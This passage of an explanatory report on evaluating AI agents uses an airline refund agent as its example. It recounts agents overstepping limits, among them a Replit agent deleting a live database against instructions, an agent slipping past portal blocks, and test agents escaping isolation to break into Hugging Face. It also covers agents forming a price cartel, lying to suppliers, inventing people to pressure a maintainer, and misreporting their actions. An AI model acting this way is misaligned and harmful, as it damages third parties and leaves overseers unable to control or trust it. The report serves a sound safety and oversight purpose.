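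Both studies matter to the airline if its passengers start using their own agents to claim refunds. A passenger with a stronger agent might then get more money than another passenger with an identical claim. The airline should test the same claim with several models playing the customer, and check that the policy alone determines the outcome.

### Paid work and agents in production

Another definition of success is whether a client would accept the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. People compared each agent's work with what a paid professional had delivered. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Those agents are now a year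 old, so the figure is useful mainly as a baseline for newer ones.

Many companies already use agents despite a rate that low, partly because they give them much smaller jobs. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments in detail. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

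A limit of ten steps gives errors little chance to compound, and the person who intervenes can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it. The survey therefore shows that agents are useful under these limits, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work without them.

In Project Vend, Anthropic never gave the agent Claudius direct access to a payment system, so a person had to approve each purchase, even in the more successful second phase. The agent Luna had a corporate card and far more freedom, but it also had a harder business to run, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the extra freedom hurt Luna's results.

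### Failures between agents

Adding a second agent to check the first may catch mistakes, but it can also create new ones. The standard account of these problems is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected records of more than 1,600 runs from seven systems of cooperating agents. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Some came from the design of the system, such as an agent ignoring its assigned role. Others arose between agents, for example when one withheld information another needed. In the third group, agents stopped too early or didn't check the result properly.

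In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Cash proved a weak check on Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which also gave up revenue. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it sometimes chatted with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence".

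Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive. That agent ran on the same model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, so it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and neither saw a problem with the onion contract. Another agent, which designed and ordered custom T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic thinks that a clear division of work helped, because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The airline would probably gain more from software that enforces its refund limit than from a second copy of the same model that approves each refund.

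Agents can also collude at customers' expense. In the Vending-Bench Arena, each agent is scored on its own balance, but the agents may email and trade with each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. The newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In a cartel, every agent may follow its instructions and increase its profit while customers pay more, so neither the balances nor a check for failed tasks would reveal the problem. To detect it, an evaluator has to read the agents' messages or compare their prices with those in a game without collusion.

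The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is encouraging, but it was observed in a handful of games with different opponents. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, so a model that behaves better towards its competitors may not be more honest with everyone else.

### Who pays for the mistake

Claudius lost the shop money by selling metal cubes below cost, and it put customers at risk by telling them to pay into an account that didn't exist. Profit is a much more reliable measure of the first kind of error than of the second, and it can even rise when an agent harms other people. In Vending-Bench, an agent that refuses a justified refund ends the year with a higher balance, unless it loses later sales as a result.

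The airline faces the same problem. A refund that its agent pays by mistake appears in the accounts, but a wrongly refused refund saves the airline money, and the airline learns of the error only if the passenger complains. The airline should therefore have people check a sample of refusals and report what errors cost passengers separately from what they cost the airline. Complaints alone will miss many cases. In Project Deal, the people whom Haiku represented rated their deals as fair, and they had no reason to complain about a better price that they never saw.

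The passenger also didn't choose the agent, can't read its logs and can't switch it off. The same is true of the supplier that cut its price because of an invented quote, and to a large extent of Luna's employees. The employees at least have the usual protections, because Andon Labs formally employs them. But etailment, citing Der Spiegel, reports that the lab had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for problems themselves.

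Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Until they do, there is a good practical case for making the company that deploys an agent pay for the harm the agent causes to others. The company chose the agent and is the only party that can limit what it does. If other people pay for the harm, the company has little financial reason to look for the agent's errors.

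## Incidents, and deciding what an agent may do unsupervised

A company limits the harm its agent can do mainly by deciding which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which the software blocks. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, those limits were missing or failed. Most of these incidents happened during tests, so they are also relevant to how evaluators should run their own tests.

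### Four incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to change nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

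The next incident involved a web portal where Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes statistics for researchers. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from another government body and turned to the Medicare portal. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got round the blocks. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government rated the impact as low.

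Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, but didn't notify Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It emailed a public inbox, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

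A more damaging incident occurred during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which agents exploit faults in software to obtain a hidden answer. In July 2026, agents running with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other. They set up a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the agents' behaviour for the non-profit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 joined the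 attack.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage caused by the agents in early July didn't know how significant this was.

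That same month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks that agents had to break into. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security alarm flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

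### Running a test without harming anyone

The task itself can lead an agent to act outside its limits. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In some of the British runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. Still, evaluators should already be checking that each task has a solution in order to get a fair score, and this check also makes the test safer.

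An unsolvable task can show whether an agent will stop and say that it can't solve it, provided that the agent can't reach anything real. OpenAI now runs a test of this kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a check on whether the model avoids a honeypot (a tempting target planted by the testers) while it works on difficult ExploitGym problems.

Agents can also do harm while trying to earn points that don't exist. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read online that ExploitGym also checks how an agent found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

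AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary. AISI now requires a reason for each decision to allow internet access, and it is building controls that restrict which parts of the network an agent can use.

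Both organisations also lacked live monitoring designed for the tests. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is fast enough for an attack that takes days, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, so software has to block that kind of action in advance.

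More safeguards can make a test less informative about what a model can do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in the ChatGPT harness with its usual instructions. Tests without those safeguards therefore overstate the danger to ordinary customers, but they show what can happen inside a company that runs its models without them.

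The airline has an easier job, since it doesn't need to know what its agent could do with every restriction removed. It can test on a copy of the booking system, with a payment tool that records each refund without sending money and an email tool that can't reach real passengers.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

The Decoder reported that by August 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but neither number measures how often agents misbehave.

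The number of known incidents depends on how hard people look for them and on what companies choose to publish. Shortly before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for possible incidents. Fortune (2026) describes how outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board, which OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose.

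It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or 700. AISI's 19 actions came from ten runs, and most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

Even when the number of runs is known, incident rates are hard to generalise. Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These rates come from one test with open internet access, filters switched off and some faulty prompts. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a total of 44 runs, but even if those runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a rate as high as 6.6%.

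Incidents are more useful as a source of test cases. The airline could base a test on Replit's failure by checking what its own agent does when someone tells it to make no changes and then gives it a task that seems to require one.

### Sorting the actions

The airline can begin by listing everything its agent is able to do, then asking of each action whether staff could undo it and how much harm it could cause:

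| Action | Can the airline undo it? | Harm if wrong | Starting permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | No, once the agent has revealed the details | Exposes a passenger's plans | Alone, after software has checked the customer's identity |
| Issue a travel credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | Small | Alone, with spot checks |
| Refund up to $200 | Rarely | At most $200 | Alone, once tests show a low enough error rate |
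| Refund more than $200 | Rarely | Possibly thousands of dollars | A person approves |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, if somebody notices | The passenger loses the money | A person approves, until tests show a low enough error rate |
| Pay a card or account other than the one used for the booking | No | Theft | Software blocks it |

The last row is an absolute limit. No success rate elsewhere makes up for breaking it, and no practical number of test runs could show that the agent never will. The payment system itself should reject payments that break the limit, whatever the agent sends, and the agent's login should not allow it to change that rule. An instruction in the prompt is not enough. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its reasoning that "This is arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. A second control, such as an alarm on unusual payments, is sensible because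 the payment system's software could have faults. OpenAI's isolation also relied on software, and its agents found previously unknown faults in it.

### Setting a threshold for each class

For most of the other actions, the airline can compare the cost of a review with the losses it prevents. Let e be the agent's error rate for one class of action, L the average loss when an error goes through, r the cost of one review, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. An average review prevents a loss of e × d × L. It is worth its cost when e is higher than:

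r / (d × L)

Suppose a review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors. The last column gives the number of independent test runs, all without an error, that would show with 95% confidence that the agent is below the threshold:

| Action | Average loss per error | Threshold for working alone | Error-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel credit | $20 | 6.25% | 47 |
| Refund up to $200 | $100 | 1.25% | 239 |
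| Refusal | $150 | 0.83% | 358 |
| Refund more than $200 | $800 | 0.16% | 1,916 |

Now suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, whatever their size, and handles 6,000 small and 1,000 large ones a month:

| | Small refunds | Large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the agent works alone | 60 | 10 |
| Loss if the agent works alone | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of reviewing everything | $6,000 | $1,000 |
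| Loss from errors the reviewer misses | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| Total with review | $7,200 | $2,600 |

With the same error rate, the airline should let the agent pay small refunds alone and have a person approve the large ones.

For refusals, L has to include the passenger's loss. If the airline counted only its own loss, L would be close to zero and reviewing refusals would never seem worthwhile. The formula also uses only averages, so it is unsuitable for an action whose worst outcome the airline could not accept, even if the average loss is small.

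### Widening permissions

An agent with a true error rate of 1% is so close to the 1.25% threshold that it would typically take more than 4,000 runs to show that its rate is below the threshold. The airline could gather much of that evidence while the agent is in use. At first, the agent would only propose refunds, and staff would decide each case before seeing its proposal. If they saw the proposal first, their agreement would be weaker evidence that it was right. The agent could then pay refunds of up to $50 without approval, and the airline could raise the limit in steps as random checks of completed refunds supported each increase.

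Errors may come in clusters. If the airline changed its policy and the agent misread the new text, it could get every request of one kind wrong until somebody noticed. A limit on each refund also caps this loss. At 200 small refunds a day, the airline could lose at most $40,000 a day.

Permissions also have to be reduced when the evidence supporting them no longer applies. After any change to the model, harness, tools or policy, the agent should go back to only proposing refunds until it has passed the tests again. The tests should include forbidden requests, timeouts and tasks it can't complete with the tools it has.

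### Does human review catch the errors?

The example assumes 80%, which may be too generous. At two minutes each, 7,000 refunds a month take 233 hours to check. If the airline employs one reviewer with 150 hours available, that person has 77 seconds per refund. Software teams face the same problem when agents write code faster than people can read it.

Careless review is hard to detect when errors are rare. If 99% of refunds are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. Reviewers will probably also start to approve without looking if most of the alarms they see are false. This can happen when harmful runs are rare, because a monitor that flags even 2% of harmless runs can then raise many more false alarms than real ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may mistakenly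 stop legitimate tasks, including long agent runs, and that users may have to review what was flagged.

Poor review also distorts the threshold. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the threshold for large refunds rises from 0.16% to 0.63%, so an agent with a 0.5% error rate would qualify to work alone even though it has not improved. The airline should improve the reviews or reduce the amount the agent can pay.

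A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Staff could insert 100 wrong refunds into the queue over a few months, with payment disabled for those cases. If reviewers caught 80 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%.

Human oversight worked in some of the incidents and failed in others. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code knew the project and was not persuaded by the invented supporters. But AISI warns that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance. People at OpenAI saw the early signs in May, but the agents' activity continued. Noticing a problem helps little unless the person who notices can stop the run or reach someone who can.

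Approval also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task didn't cover attacks on real systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation to continue. The airline's harness should accept approvals only through a channel that no agent or customer can write to. It should also build the request shown to the reviewer from its own record of the agent's actions, because the agent's account may be wrong.

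### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's tests in late 2026 show why permissions shouldn't carry over to a new model. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI noted that models' ability to recognise tests limits what such results can show.

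The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse, and on 28 September OpenAI said that it had shelved the model, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

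The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. An airline that retested only the success rate might therefore have concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra was an improvement. It would also have needed to test whether the agent stops when a tool rejects its request, asks before going further, and reports its actions correctly.

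Press accounts give no error rates for these tests, and OpenAI set the standard itself, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Still, the decision shows that a developer can make staying within authorised scope a condition for release, separate from capability.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests at the same time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of data-analysis test questions correctly on all five attempts. That is useful evidence of consistency, but the airline would still have to test whether the model stays within its refund limit.

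### What the rules require

Existing law covers some of what agents do. Australia prohibits computer intrusions, and a government task force is examining whether the Medicare breach was an offence and whether current law is adequate for AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. New AI safety legislation could follow in 2027. For now, OpenAI's reporting largely depends on its own promises. Kwon told the October hearing that the company would notify affected organisations even before it fully understood what had happened. He also said that real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government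 hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, interrupt them and override their output. It also says that the people overseeing a system should be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but probably not an airline's refund agent.

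Ordinary civil law can make a company pay for its chatbot's mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When the case reached a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger a little over C$800, including interest and fees.
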